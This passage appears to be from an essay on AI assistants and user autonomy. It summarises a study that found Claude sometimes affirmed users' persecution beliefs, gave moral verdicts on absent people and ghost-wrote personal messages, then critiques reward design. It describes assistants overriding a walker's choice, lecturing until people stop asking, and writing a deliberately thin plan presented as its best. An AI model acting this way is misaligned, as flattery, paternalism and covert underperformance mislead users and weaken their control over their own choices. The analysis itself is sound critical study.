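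In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, signs that a conversation could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. In some conversations, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed they were being persecuted. In others, it gave firm moral verdicts on people who weren't there, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

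Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though the rate was substantially higher for personal subjects such as relationships. At a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 10 million conversations a day would still have 5,000 severe cases daily. Disempowerment potential also became more common over time. However, the study measured only potential, and someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may have read it carefully and agreed with every word.

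Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Not everyone rates their conversations, and the association doesn't prove that disempowerment causes approval. But a helpfulness score trained on ratings like these may well reward the assistant for making people less independent.

Multiplying a response's helpfulness score by its safety score would not protect the user's choice. Suppose someone wants to write to an estranged sister. A complete, polished letter might score 0.9 for helpfulness, and a conversation that helps the user work out what they want to tell her might score 0.7. Neither breaks a safety policy, so both get a safety score of 1, and the letter gets the higher reward. That is the right result if the user wants a complete letter, but the letter would get the same reward if it replaced the user's own view of the quarrel.

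### Where helpfulness is a poor stand-in for freedom

OpenAI's helpfulness score has another gap, because it rewards both direct and indirect help. An excellent plan for the winter crossing scores well because it does what the walker asked. If both plans comply with the safety policy, an equally good plan for an easy valley walk could earn the same reward for supporting the walker's wellbeing, even though it overrides the walker's choice. Giving credit for indirect help only when the policy rules out direct help would fix this.

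Scoring each answer also misses requests that people stop making. A walker who has received three lectures on avalanches may plan the next trip without asking anyone. The assistant's average score could even rise, because it would no longer get the requests it handled worst. To detect this, as with the walker who stays at home, the developer would have to compare what people ask for and do over several months.

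Finally, users can only work around an intervention if they know about it. After a refusal, they at least know to look elsewhere. But if an assistant wrote a deliberately thin plan for the winter crossing and presented it as its best work, the walker would have no reason to look for a better one, and a count of refusals would not include the intervention.
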